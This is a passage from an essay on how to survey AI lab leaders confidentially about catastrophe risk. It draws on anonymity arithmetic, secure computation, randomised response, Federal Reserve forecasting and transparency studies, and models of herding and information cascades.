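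Randomly choosing whose answers are published with names would separate the effect of being named from the effect of selection. An organiser could recruit 400 lab employees and only then tell a randomly chosen half that their names would appear with their answers. If answers had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which roughly fits the AI Impacts quartiles, the difference between the two halves' averages would have a standard error of about 2 points. That is small enough to detect a moderate effect, provided that people told they would be named did not drop out. With six chief executives split into two groups of three, the standard error would be 18 points, which is too large for the experiment to work with leaders.

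### Executives who answered unnamed

Chief executives answer questions about disaster when their names aren't published. In June 2023, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 of them at an online meeting. Most ran companies outside the AI industry, such as retailers, drug makers and manufacturers. According to CNN, 8% said AI could destroy humanity within five years and another 34% said within ten, while 58% said it could never happen. The institute released percentages without linking anyone to an answer.

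The poll shows that busy executives will respond, but that a quick question yields little information. Someone who says that AI *could* destroy humanity might put the probability at 1% or 60%. In a separate question, 58% said that talk of a potential AI catastrophe was not overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% of them said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of a catastrophe was not overstated. They must have had a lesser catastrophe in mind or answered without much thought.

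The Bank of England's Systemic Risk Survey is a more careful model. Twice a year it asks executives responsible for risk management or treasury at banks, insurers and investment firms how likely a high-impact event in the British financial system is, both within twelve months and over the following years. They answer on a scale from very low to very high. The Bank publishes the share of respondents who picked each answer, but not which firm picked what. These executives resemble lab leaders in some ways, since they have inside knowledge, compete with each other and answer to an institution that supervises many of their firms. But a verbal scale doesn't give a numerical probability, and one person's "low" may be another's "medium". The survey also has several dozen respondents, so each is harder to identify than a member of a very small group would be.

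### What the mean of six answers gives away

Suppose six chief executives answer a confidential survey with 2%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 25%, and the organiser publishes only the mean, 12%. The answers must add up to 72 points. If everyone knows from earlier interviews that two of the six estimate the risk at 25% and 20%, those two account for 45 points. The other four answers must therefore add up to 27 points, which means that they average 6.75% and at most one of them can be above 13.5%.

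Rounding the mean to a whole number would hide little. The true mean could lie anywhere from 11.5% to 12.5%, so the other four would still average between 6% and 7.5%. Members of the group can work out more than the public because each can also subtract their own answer. The one who said 2% knows that the remaining three average a little over 8%.

Repeating the survey is riskier still. If the member who said 2% retires and the other five answer as before, the mean rises to 14%. Five answers with a mean of 14% add up to 70 points, so anyone who assumes the five gave the same answers both times can subtract 70 from the earlier total of 72 to get the retired member's answer.

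Outsiders can also hurt someone by guessing a leader's answer wrongly. Amodei's public 25% covers more than extinction, so he might give a much lower number when asked about extinction alone. If he wrote 10% and the published mean were still 12%, the other four leaders would average 12.5%. Newspapers that assumed he wrote 25% would report that the others averaged 8.75%. The leaders they accused of complacency could correct the figure only by giving up their own anonymity.

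Details about respondents can also help identify them. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, 60 to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Omni's summary doesn't name the professors, but their colleagues could probably identify them. Giving job titles at AI companies would have the same effect, because each company has one chief executive.

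In a very small group, even a list of participants can reveal who refused to take part or asked for anonymity. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on the prospect of conscious computers, thanks 26 participants by name, with their consent, and thanks the rest anonymously. Readers can infer almost nothing about the others from that list, because many experts could have taken part. In a survey of six lab leaders, anyone could work out from a list of four names which two had refused or asked to stay anonymous. Some of the Nordic researchers said that too little is known to make any estimate, and Altman has said nearly the same. A survey of leaders should therefore let people take part without giving a number, so that refusing to estimate does not look like refusing to answer.

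### Publishing less, later, or about more people

In a small group, each member can also shift the result substantially. If the leader who believes 20% writes 2%, the mean falls from 12% to 9%. He faces no consequences, since nobody can trace the answer to him. Anonymity may strengthen the motive to influence the result, because a leader who misstates his view in public has to defend it afterwards. The table shows how the choice of what to publish affects both problems for the same six answers.

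| What the organiser publishes | What outsiders can infer about the other four | If the leader who believes 20% writes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: 12% | They average 6.75% | Falls to 9% |
| Median: 10% | Three are at or below 10%, one at or above | Falls to 6.5% |
| Range: 2% to 25% | At least one said exactly 2% | No change |
| Number at 10% or more: three | Exactly one said 10% or more | Falls to two |
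| Mean of 18 people: 12% | With 12 more people, the other 16 average 10.7% | Falls to 11% |

A median of six answers protects well against leaders who exaggerate a danger they already consider high, but poorly against leaders who understate it. Statisticians often recommend the median because one extreme answer cannot move it far, which holds when that answer stays on the same side of the middle as the leader's real estimate. If the leader who believes 20% wrote 100%, the median would still be 10%, while the mean would rise above 25%. But when he writes 2%, his answer crosses the middle, and the median falls further than the mean. Another drawback is that in a group with an odd number of members, the median is one member's exact answer, though outsiders may not know whose.

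Publishing the range of answers hides those in the middle but reveals the highest and lowest, which come from the leaders with the most to fear from being identified. Reporters would ask each company in turn whether its chief executive was the one who said 2%. Publishing how many leaders gave an answer at or above a threshold is better, because it doesn't reveal how far anyone is from the threshold. It conveys less, but "three of six put the chance at 10% or more" would still be news.

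Adding the chief scientist and the head of safety from each company makes a panel of 18, so no single false answer of that size can move the mean by more than a point. However, several of the added people's answers would be easy to subtract from the total. Hubinger, for example, has publicly said that his estimate is above 10%. Heads of safety may also worry more than their employers do, if only because people who worry about AI apply for such jobs, in which case the average would no longer describe the chief executives. Publishing their average separately would recreate the group of six. A chief scientist who suspects that his employer will ask what he wrote may also give the answer his employer would give.

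Delaying publication weakens both concern for reputation and the influence motive, because an estimate sealed for three years cannot upset this year's share sale or influence a bill now before a legislature. It also makes the estimate much less useful. The AI Impacts results appeared some 21 months after respondents gave their answers, which they did before any of them could have known about the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano's estimate of what might happen within a year would be useless after a two-year delay. A long delay suits estimates for 2050 better, but a leader who expects still to be running his company when his estimate is published gains less from it.

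### Calculating the result without an organiser

Secure multi-party computation lets several people calculate a joint result without showing their own figures to anyone, including the survey's organiser. Danish farmers used it in 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet without disclosing their bids, and employers in Boston have used it to measure pay gaps without revealing their payroll data.

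The method needs only addition to compute a simple average. Suppose three leaders, A, B and C, have estimates of 25%, 20% and 3%. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,048 counts as 48. Leader A picks two numbers at random, 412 and 871, and then chooses a third, 742, so that all three add up to 2,025, which counts as 25. He keeps one of the three numbers and sends one to each of the other leaders. B and C do the same with their own estimates.

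| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum, last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 412 | 871 | 742 | 25 |
| B's answer | 305 | 940 | 775 | 20 |
| C's answer | 118 | 264 | 621 | 3 |
| Total each leader announces | 835 | 75 | 138 | 48 |

Each leader adds up the pieces in his own column and announces the total. The three totals add up to 1,048, which counts as 48, and dividing by three gives a mean of 16%. B has seen only 871 from A, and A was equally likely to send that number whatever his estimate. With six leaders, five would have to pool everything they know to work out the sixth's answer, and they could do that from the published mean anyway.

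Secure computation removes the risk of a leak by the organiser and most of the risk from courts, since there is no central file to leak or subpoena. A court could still question a leader directly. The method also leaves the mean unchanged, so outsiders can still subtract the 25% and the 20% from it, and a leader who enters 2% instead of 20% still moves it by 3 points. Secure computation therefore helps most when the group also agrees to publish less. For example, software can work out whether at least half of the leaders put the chance at 10% or more and report only yes or no, without anyone seeing the mean.

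### Why coin tosses do not help

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people by making each answer unreliable. Suppose an organiser asks eight leaders whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Each leader tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the leader tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. On average, the second toss determines half the answers, so a leader whose yes leaks out can attribute it to chance.

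The organiser can undo the randomness on average. If a share p of the leaders would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

q = p/2 + 1/4

so the estimate of p is 2q − 1/2. Doubling q also doubles its error. With n respondents the standard error of the estimate is 2√(q(1 − q)/n), which for eight people and q near one half comes to about 35 percentage points. That formula treats the eight as a sample from a larger population. If the organiser cares only about these eight, the coins alone contribute about 31 points, which is hardly better.

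If five of the eight leaders say yes, the estimate is that 75% of them put the chance at 10% or more, with the usual 95% interval running from about 8% to well past 100%. Four yes answers would suggest that half the group puts the chance that high, but randomization would produce four or more about one time in nine even if none of them did. Despite this noise, each leader gets rather weak protection, since someone whose true answer is yes says yes three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says yes one time in four. Anyone who learned that a particular leader had said yes could triple the odds they gave to yes being his true answer.

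The method is workable with larger groups. About 400 respondents would reduce the standard error to 5 points, and the labs employ enough researchers for that. More than 1,000 of them have signed a letter, attached to Marks's post, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

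## What central banks found when they hid or published forecasters' names

Central banks have long collected forecasts from people with reputations to protect, and have sometimes published their names. Most of these forecasters are outside economists, but the US Federal Reserve also publishes forecasts by its own officials. Like lab leaders, these officials help bring about what they forecast, because they set interest rates. The evidence from both groups only weakly supports the idea that hiding names makes forecasts more honest, and publishing names has had benefits as well as drawbacks.

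### Economists under code numbers

The most prominent anonymous survey of economists is the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. *Introducing* (Croushore, 1993) counted 36 participants in one round, including 13 from Wall Street firms and eight from banks. Every quarter the bank's staff collect forecasts of growth, inflation, unemployment and other quantities. Participants also give the probability that the American economy will shrink in each of the next few quarters. These probabilities resemble catastrophe estimates in form, since each gives the chance of a defined bad event by a set date.

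The bank publishes the forecasts under code numbers. It also lists recent participants by name but never links a name to a forecast, according to *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019). Economists usually call the survey anonymous, but it is confidential, because the staff know who made each forecast.

Croushore argued that withholding names lets economists forecast what they believe, even when it contradicts their firm's official position, and take extreme views without feeling pressure to conform. But anonymous forecasters get no credit for good forecasts or blame for bad ones, and some economists suspect that this makes them less accurate.

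Croushore and Stark also defend hiding names, but for nearly the opposite reason. They cite research suggesting that when surveys print names, some forecasters seek publicity with extreme forecasts. Both arguments can be right, because a panel may include some people who hide unusual beliefs and others who claim unusual beliefs they don't hold. If it includes both, nobody can tell whether hiding names worked by checking whether the answers spread out or moved closer together.

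Some panellists have contradicted the organisation that surveys them. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve announced a 2% inflation target, and the survey for the second quarter of that year included a question about how this affected long-run forecasts. Eight panellists said they did not believe the Fed would meet its target, and they forecast inflation above 2%. A lab leader might be as frank with a regulator, though nobody knows whether those eight would have said the same under their own names.

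### Older forecasters and bolder forecasts

*Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) examined economists' forecasts for the coming year, which *Business Week* used to print with their names. Forecasters became more radical as they grew older and more established. The radical forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy got worse with age. If experience had taught forecasters to trust good private information, their bolder forecasts should have been more accurate. Lamont concluded that concern for reputation was affecting what they published.

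In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark tested an earlier version of this finding on the Philadelphia data, and his results contradicted it. He argued that the two surveys' different methods could explain the conflict. The likely explanation is that the Philadelphia survey withholds forecasters' names, since an established economist gains nothing from a bold forecast if nobody knows he made it.

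On this reading, publishing names distorted the forecasts and anonymity removed the distortion, which may have been exaggeration by older forecasters, herding by younger ones, or both. Lab leaders are more like the older forecasters, since they hardly need to prove their competence. If Lamont's pattern carried over to them, they would exaggerate when named and give answers closer to the consensus when anonymous. But age may also have made the economists overconfident, which would affect their anonymous forecasts too.

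### What the comparison of surveys leaves open

Marinovic and colleagues estimated the size of the distortion in *Business Week* forecasts. They fitted their model, in which each forecast is a weighted average of the consensus and a private signal, to 1,318 forecasts of American growth from 1972 to 2004. Forecasters exaggerated their private signals, giving them a weight of about 0.27 when 0.13 would have been most accurate. The best weight was low because the signals were poor, and the variance of their errors was about 6.5 times that of growth. An economist whose private evidence pointed to growth 2 points above the consensus should have raised her forecast by about a quarter of a point, but she typically raised it by about half a point.

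The estimate has a weakness when applied to individual forecasters. The fitted numbers imply that forecasts made in the same year should have had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but the actual standard deviation averaged 0.84. Most of the variation came from the whole panel moving up or down together from year to year. The model assumes that public information is the same every year, so if the whole panel overreacted to a year's news, that would show up in the estimate as individual exaggeration.

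Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were even more dispersed than those in the named one. If printing names tempts economists to exaggerate, hiding them should have the opposite effect. They thought anonymous forecasters might exaggerate more, but said this needed closer study. The surveys also had different participants, and anonymous forecasters may have taken less care or felt freer to give unusual estimates that they believed.

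Hiding names may also have little effect on what forecasters submit. Industry experts cited by Marinovic and colleagues say that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the numbers they have already prepared for publication. Producing a separate, more honest forecast takes effort and brings them no benefit, and they may also worry that the survey's editor would notice the difference.

A lab leader who has said 25% in public has the same reasons to repeat that number on a confidential form. He may also have another reason, because a different number would show the organiser that he had misled the public, and a court might later obtain the form. An anonymous survey would remove that worry but give him no reason to work out a new answer. An organiser could reduce the problem by asking about an event or period for which the leader has no public number to copy.

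The best comparison would be between named and anonymous forecasts that the same person made at the same time. Marinovic and colleagues suggest looking for such pairs, since the list of Philadelphia participants might allow researchers to match coded forecasts to published ones. Successful matches would also show that the survey's codes do not protect the anonymity of people who give the same answer twice.

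### When a test finds herding that is not there

Even with good data, the usual tests can mistake other behaviour for herding or exaggeration. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that this happens when forecasters disagree for reasons unrelated to private information. Suppose an economist's best estimate of growth is the consensus, 2%, but a quirk of her statistical model leads her to report 3%. Growth will on average turn out nearer to 2%. Over many forecasts, a researcher would see that she overshoots whenever she departs from the consensus, and might conclude that she exaggerates for effect. Random differences like this could also explain some of the exaggeration in the *Business Week* data.

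A forecaster who has not caught up with the news causes a similar problem. The consensus includes information she lacks, so she would have done better to move towards it. The tests cannot distinguish her from someone who saw the consensus and deliberately gave it the wrong weight.

Clements applied the tests to growth and inflation forecasts from the Philadelphia survey for 1981 to 2013. After allowing for the tests' false alarms, he found little evidence of concerted herding or exaggeration. One would hope for this result in a survey that hides names, but he had no named group for comparison, so hiding the names may have made no difference. He also doubted that macroeconomic forecasters have much useful information that others lack. If they don't, hiding their names could not have revealed much. Lab leaders may have more to reveal because they have seen unreleased models.

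In Germany, forecasters whose names are never published still lean towards the consensus. The research institute ZEW asks financial experts whether they expect share prices to rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months, and publishes only the combined result. In *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters* (2009), Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf studied 453 participants' answers between 1991 and 2008 and found that they moved with the previous round's average. When that average rose by two standard deviations, the chance that an individual predicted a rise in American share prices, usually 39%, went up by about 14 percentage points.

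Rangvid and colleagues do not regard this as herding, because nobody outside the institute could judge an individual's record. They compare the stock market to a newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would find prettiest. Share prices depend on what other investors expect, so a sensible forecaster considers those expectations even if the investors have no special knowledge. In support, they found that forecasters whose pay depended on beating a market benchmark relied about 10% more on the consensus than a comparison group, while those judged on absolute results relied on it about 20% less.

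The study makes a good case against concern for reputation as an explanation for herding, but a weaker one against information cascades. Rangvid and colleagues argue that people cannot follow individual forecasts they never see. But every participant saw the last average and could have followed it because they thought the others had information they lacked. A survey of lab leaders that published its average each year would let them do the same, even if it kept their names secret.

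Keynes's contest also has a rough counterpart in AI. The chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how careful the other companies are, which depends on what their leaders believe. If a leader learned that his rivals were more worried than he had thought, he might expect them to slow down, and so honestly lower his own estimate. A leader who changes his estimate after hearing the others may therefore be reasoning well about what they will do.

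### Officials who forecast and also decide

Federal Reserve officials are a closer parallel to lab leaders than outside economists are. When every post is filled, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, brings together seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional reserve banks. All 19 participants join the discussion and submit forecasts, but only 12 vote at a time. The governors and the president of the New York bank always vote, and the other presidents take turns.

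Four times a year, the participants submit projections of growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate before a meeting, and they may revise them during it. The Fed then publishes the interest-rate projections as a chart of unnamed dots, known as the dot plot. It releases the names much later, after about ten years for the 1990s forecasts that researchers have studied most. Analysts try to guess from the officials' speeches which dot is whose.

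Because the officials' own decisions affect the economy, each official assumes when forecasting that the committee will follow the policy he or she considers appropriate. Two officials who agree about the economy may therefore publish different inflation forecasts because they assume different interest rates. Catastrophe estimates have the same problem. A leader who expects his company to stop before anything dangerous happens will give a lower number than one who assumes that everyone keeps racing, even if they agree about the technology. A questionnaire for lab leaders should state which policy to assume, or ask for separate estimates with and without a slowdown.

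In 2026 the dot plot also showed how little privacy a small group offers. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May and dislikes the chart, could not withhold his forecast unnoticed. The June chart had only 18 dots, as Saphir reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (2026). Everyone could guess whose was missing, and ECO's *A nova Fed de Warsh* (2026) notes that Warsh confirmed it was his.

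Warsh objects that officials are human and hold on to their forecasts longer than they should once the whole world knows them. He also thinks that policymakers can become prisoners of their own words, according to Business Standard's *A new US Fed*. Hiding names only partly answers this, because officials still know which dots are theirs and may dislike moving them. The problem is worse for lab leaders, because their best-known estimates carry their names. Musk's 10 to 20%, for example, has hardly changed since 2024, even though AI systems have changed a great deal.

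The Fed may alter the dot plot or drop it. Cato Institute's *Make the Fed’s Report to Congress Worth Reading* says that a communications task force Warsh set up in June is examining the projections. In October he announced that one meeting in 2027 would deal only with broad strategy. NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027, Eyes Price Stability* reports that members will not vote on rates at that meeting and that he expects no policy statement afterwards. He wants officials to have time to think about large questions over longer periods.

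### Forecasting to influence colleagues

In *Do FOMC Members Herd?* (2011), Jan-Christoph Rülke and Peter Tillmann used the older forecasts, with names attached, to check whether officials herd. When the officials made these forecasts, the Fed published only summaries of them in its reports to Congress. Rülke and Tillmann found no herding in the growth and unemployment forecasts. They found the opposite of herding in the inflation forecasts, where members placed themselves away from the consensus, and nonvoting members did so more than voting members.

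Clements' warning applies to this result, since random differences between officials' forecasts would also look like exaggeration. But randomness alone would not explain why the effect was stronger among non-voting members, unless their forecasts were also more erratic.

Tillmann proposed a reason in *Strategic Forecasting on the FOMC*, published the same year. Non-voting members who favoured higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured lower rates forecast less. A high inflation forecast is an argument for raising rates, so Tillmann concluded that these members were using their forecasts to influence a decision they could not vote on. Sincere belief does not easily explain the difference between voters and non-voters, because an official who expects more inflation because he worries about it would also expect more in the years when he has a vote.

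These officials distorted their forecasts even though the public would not see their names for years. Hiding names from the public could not remove their motive to influence policy, because the people they wanted to influence were in the room. A regulator who receives confidential filings from lab leaders would likewise be someone those leaders want to influence. The heads of smaller companies might have the strongest reason to distort their estimates, since they have less say over how fast the industry moves, just as the officials without a vote had less say over interest rates.

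### What happened when the Fed published its discussions

The Fed has also published transcripts of what its officials said to each other. For years its staff had recorded the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members believed that nobody kept a lasting record. In the autumn of 1993 it emerged that typed transcripts existed, and under pressure from Congress the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare meetings at which members thought they were speaking privately with later ones at which they knew the public would eventually read the transcripts.

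The transcripts show that officials disagreed more often than their votes suggested. Ellen Meade reported in 2005 that in meetings held under Alan Greenspan, members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion but formally voted against it only 7.5% of the time. Some who disagreed but voted in favor may have been persuaded, or may have thought the difference too small to be worth a public dispute. Nobody has been able to compare lab leaders' private opinions with their public positions in this way.

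Something similar may have happened in 2026. In June, nine of the 18 unnamed dots showed interest rates rising by the end of the year, Business Standard reported. In July, three members publicly voted for an immediate rise, according to the Cato Institute. The comparison is loose, because some of the nine had no vote and others may have wanted to wait. But the three votes show that officials will dissent under their own names when they feel strongly enough. The committee raised rates in September.

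In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and David Stasavage examined the effect of publishing the transcripts. They recorded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's interest rate proposal, and found that members were less likely to do so after 1993. A five-year delay was evidently not enough to keep them speaking as freely as before, so an organiser's promise to publish lab leaders' answers only after a few years may not make them candid either.

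Greenspan had expected open meetings to move the real discussion elsewhere. He warned of "public meetings merely announcing already agreed-upon positions", a remark that *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2015) quotes from Meade and Stasavage. If that happened, the later transcripts would understate how much members still disagreed in private. Fehrler and Hughes also point out that another group of economists used the same changes in the committee's discussions to support a different theory, so the transcripts establish that behaviour changed but not why.

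Publication also made some officials work harder. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the transcripts using software that sorts words into topics. The new rule applied to everyone on the committee, so they compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to earn, with experienced ones. The newer members began to cover more topics and cite more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy, as one would expect if they were preparing more carefully because people would read what they said.

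The newer members became more cautious in the discussion of interest rates later in the meeting. They took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the topics Greenspan raised. Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured how much each member's topics reappeared in what colleagues said afterwards. They found that the newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggested that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of independence.

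Their measure captures what officials talked about, which may not reliably show whether they made better decisions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that secrecy is always better. Lab leaders might also prepare more carefully if they had to explain their estimates under their own names. After 1993, officials prepared more but were less willing to disagree, so one compromise would be to publish each company's evidence and reasoning under its name and keep its leader's probability confidential.

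### An experiment with secrecy and publicity

Fehrler and Hughes studied the question in a laboratory, where they could control what everyone knew. They recruited 132 students in Zurich for 20 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, the computer chose at random between a blue jar, holding 11 blue balls and nine red, and a red jar with the numbers reversed. A committee of two students had to guess which jar it had chosen. Each student had a one in four chance of being well informed, which meant seeing a ball of the jar's true colour. Otherwise the student saw one ball drawn from the jar, which matched the jar's colour only 55% of the time.

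The two members reported their balls to each other, chatted for about 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose blue unless both voted for red. A third student, the observer, then learned the true colour and estimated the probability that a member had been well informed. The members earned money only from these estimates, so they could gain only by appearing to know the answer. A proper scoring rule gave the observer an incentive to estimate honestly.

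Fehrler and Hughes varied what the observer could see. The last column of the table shows how often committees would have been wrong if they had shared everything they knew and chosen the more likely jar.

| What the observer saw | Wrong overall | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision | 27% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
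| The decision and each vote | 31% | 16% | 46% | 25% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 33% | 16% | 51% | 24% |

Committees that met in secret did almost as well as their information allowed. Those that the observer watched throughout had an error rate about 9 percentage points higher than necessary. The difference between the overall error rates, 27% and 33%, could be chance, since each has a standard error of more than 3 points. But the differences for each colour of jar are statistically clear. Publicity made committees less likely to abandon the default by mistake and much less likely to abandon it when they should have.

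When committees met in secret, poorly informed members admitted it in the chat, and fewer than 1% of claims to be well informed were false. When the observer could read the chat, 51% of these claims were false, so members could not tell whose information to trust. The effect on decisions was greatest when the jar was red and a well-informed member had a partner whose ball was blue. Committees meeting in secret got all of these cases right, while those under full observation got 45% of them wrong.

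When the discussion was secret but the votes were published, well-informed members lied about the colour of their ball 19% of the time. Fehrler and Hughes had expected members to share their information as freely as under full secrecy, at least if they played the most cooperative strategy. A partner who believed the lie was likely to vote for the wrong jar, which made the liar look better by comparison. Lab leaders might face the same temptation if they discussed the risks in private and an organiser then published each leader's estimate, because each would gain from being the only one who turned out to be right.

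Observers benefited from seeing more, however. They rated well-informed members about 31 points higher than poorly informed ones under full publicity, compared with 16 points under secrecy. Observers were also paid three times as much for a correct decision when the jar was blue, and with these payments they earned no less from the committees' decisions under publicity than under secrecy. Someone who mainly fears an unnecessary change may reasonably prefer open committees. But if stopping requires all lab leaders to agree, the 51% in the table is a concern for anyone who fears they will miss a reason to stop.

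The students cared about choosing the right jar only because it made them look well informed. Lab leaders would presumably care about avoiding a catastrophe for its own sake, so the experiment probably overstates how much they would hide from each other. But they also have more to lose than a student with a few Swiss francs at stake, which could make them hide more. The failure to change the default would matter only for a panel that had to agree on a common estimate or warning, because a survey in which each leader answers separately does not need a joint decision.

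### Forecasts that come true or fail to

Economic forecasts resolve within months or a few years, and the same people make them repeatedly. Almost every finding about the economists depends on this. Lamont knew what had happened to the economy, so he could say that older forecasters were less accurate. The *Business Week* estimate rests on 33 years of known growth rates, and Clements needed the errors in people's forecasts to test for herding. Researchers could not run any of these tests on estimates of human extinction. They could only compare a leader's named and anonymous estimates, or test the leader's forecasts of nearer events.

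Forecasters whose names the public never sees also have a reason to be careful, because the survey's organiser can check their accuracy. The Philadelphia Fed's staff can track each forecaster by code number, and Marinovic and colleagues write that forecasters typically keep their place on such a panel if their long-term accuracy is satisfactory. A careless economist may therefore lose the organiser's respect without any public criticism. An organiser who surveyed lab leaders about extinction would have no forecast errors to measure. The organiser also could not replace a careless respondent with a better one, because each company has only one chief executive.

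## Sealed estimates given at the same time

Respondents to an anonymous survey can still follow one another, as the German stock-market forecasters may have done when they moved with the last published average. Sealed estimates, which the organiser opens only after everyone has answered, prevent this within a single round. Sealing alone doesn't protect leaders who worry about how their numbers will look, because the organiser can still publish each number with the leader's name.

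### How a sealed round could work

The leaders first need to agree on the question. It might ask for the chance that AI kills at least half of humanity before the end of 2035 if governments adopt no new restrictions. Each leader then writes down one probability and a page of reasons, including the evidence that influenced him most. He seals the reasons with the number, because otherwise nobody could tell later whether he had the evidence beforehand or took it from a rival. The deadline should come soon after the leaders settle the wording, because if one of them gave his number in an interview while the others were still thinking, they could follow him.

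A law firm or auditor could hold the answers until the deadline and publish them all at once, but the leaders would have to trust it not to leak them. A cryptographic commitment requires less trust. Each leader types his name, his estimate and a long string of random characters into a file, and a program called a hash function turns the file into a short code. He publishes the code before the deadline. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the estimate, and he can't later produce a different file that gives the same code. Once all the codes are public, the leaders publish their files, and anyone can rerun the program to check that each file matches its code.

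Without the random characters, a journalist could run the program on every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one produced the leader's code. Even with them, the last leader to publish his file could read the others' first and then refuse to publish his own. A neutral holder with copies of all the files could publish the missing one, and anyone could use the code to check that the holder hadn't changed it, so it makes sense to use both a commitment and a neutral holder. Neither method stops leaders from discussing their estimates before the deadline.

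### What speaking in turn does to reputation

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who make investment decisions one after the other. If the second manager cares about his reputation, he may copy the first and ignore good information of his own. The same reasoning applies to two lab leaders if a journalist asks them in turn whether AI agents will break into a major bank within a year.

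Suppose that half of all leaders are well informed and have evidence that is right 90% of the time. The other half have evidence that is right only 50% of the time, and nobody, including the leaders, knows who is well informed. On average, a leader's evidence is right 70% of the time. Everyone initially thinks a break-in is 60% likely. At the end of the year, the audience compares the evidence each leader seemed to have with what happened. The audience starts with a 50% estimate that a given leader is well informed, and raises it to 64% if his evidence was right or lowers it to 17% if it was wrong.

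The first leader says yes, which reveals that his evidence pointed to a break-in. The second leader's evidence points the other way and cancels out the first leader's, so he is back at 60%. He can expect the audience to end up giving him a 36% chance of being well informed if he honestly says no and a 45% chance if he says yes, so he copies the first leader and the audience never learns what he knew.

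If both leaders had sealed their answers, the second would have relied only on his own evidence. That evidence lowers his estimate of a break-in from 60% to 39%. An honest no then becomes the better choice for his reputation, at 46% against 35%.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this kind of herding can happen even when well-informed managers don't make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein, whose paper they were commenting on, had thought shared mistakes were necessary, because such mistakes make a disagreement between two managers reflect badly on both. In the example above, the leaders share no mistakes, and the second still copies. He is indifferent between copying and honesty only when everyone starts at exactly 50%, and Scharfstein and Stein had assumed the equivalent of that special case. Lab leaders could therefore herd in this way even if their companies' tests had nothing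 in common.

### Information cascades

People can also copy earlier speakers even when they aren't thinking about their reputation. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private tip, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels her own tip, so she goes to A because of the 51%. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and does the same. All 100 people eat at A, even though their combined tips make it almost certain that B is better.

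Banerjee points out that before people know their place in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. When people are choosing a restaurant, this would help everyone else but leave those few to choose with less information. An organiser who only wants to know what respondents think can seal all the answers without putting anyone at that disadvantage.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often a cascade goes wrong. In their simplest model, each person's private evidence is right with probability p, both answers are equally likely at the start, and anyone who is undecided tosses a coin. After two people have spoken, the chances are as follows:

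- a cascade towards the right answer: p(p + 1)/2
- a cascade towards the wrong answer: (1 − p)(2 − p)/2
- no cascade yet: p(1 − p)

When each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the first two people to answer have a 59.5% chance of starting a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of starting a wrong one, and a 21% chance of starting none. If no cascade has started, the next two people face the same odds. In a long queue, the group ends up wrong about one time in four.

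The table shows seven leaders answering the question about the bank in such a cascade. Each starts at 50%, and the right answer is yes.

| Leader | His own evidence | His estimate after hearing the others | What he says aloud | What he would have sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 30% | No | No |
| Second | No | 16% | No | No |
| Third | Yes | 43% | No | Yes |
| Fourth to seventh | Yes | 43% each | No | Yes |

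The third leader has good evidence for yes, but the two noes before him outweigh it, so he says no. The fourth knows that the third would have said no whatever his evidence, so he is in the same position, and so are the rest. The public hears seven leaders agree on the wrong answer when five of them had evidence for the right one. Across all possible runs of evidence, the majority of seven leaders is right about 75% of the time when they speak in turn and about 87% of the time when they give sealed answers.

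This result depends on the leaders giving yes-or-no answers. If the seven leaders had stated exact probabilities, they would have said 30%, 16%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 84% and 93%, because each could have worked out the evidence behind every earlier number. The last leader's 93% would have reflected all of the group's evidence. Catastrophe estimates are numbers too, which makes a complete cascade less likely than in the restaurant story. But real leaders say "very low" or round to 10 or 20%, and they often answer different questions, so a listener can infer little about their evidence.

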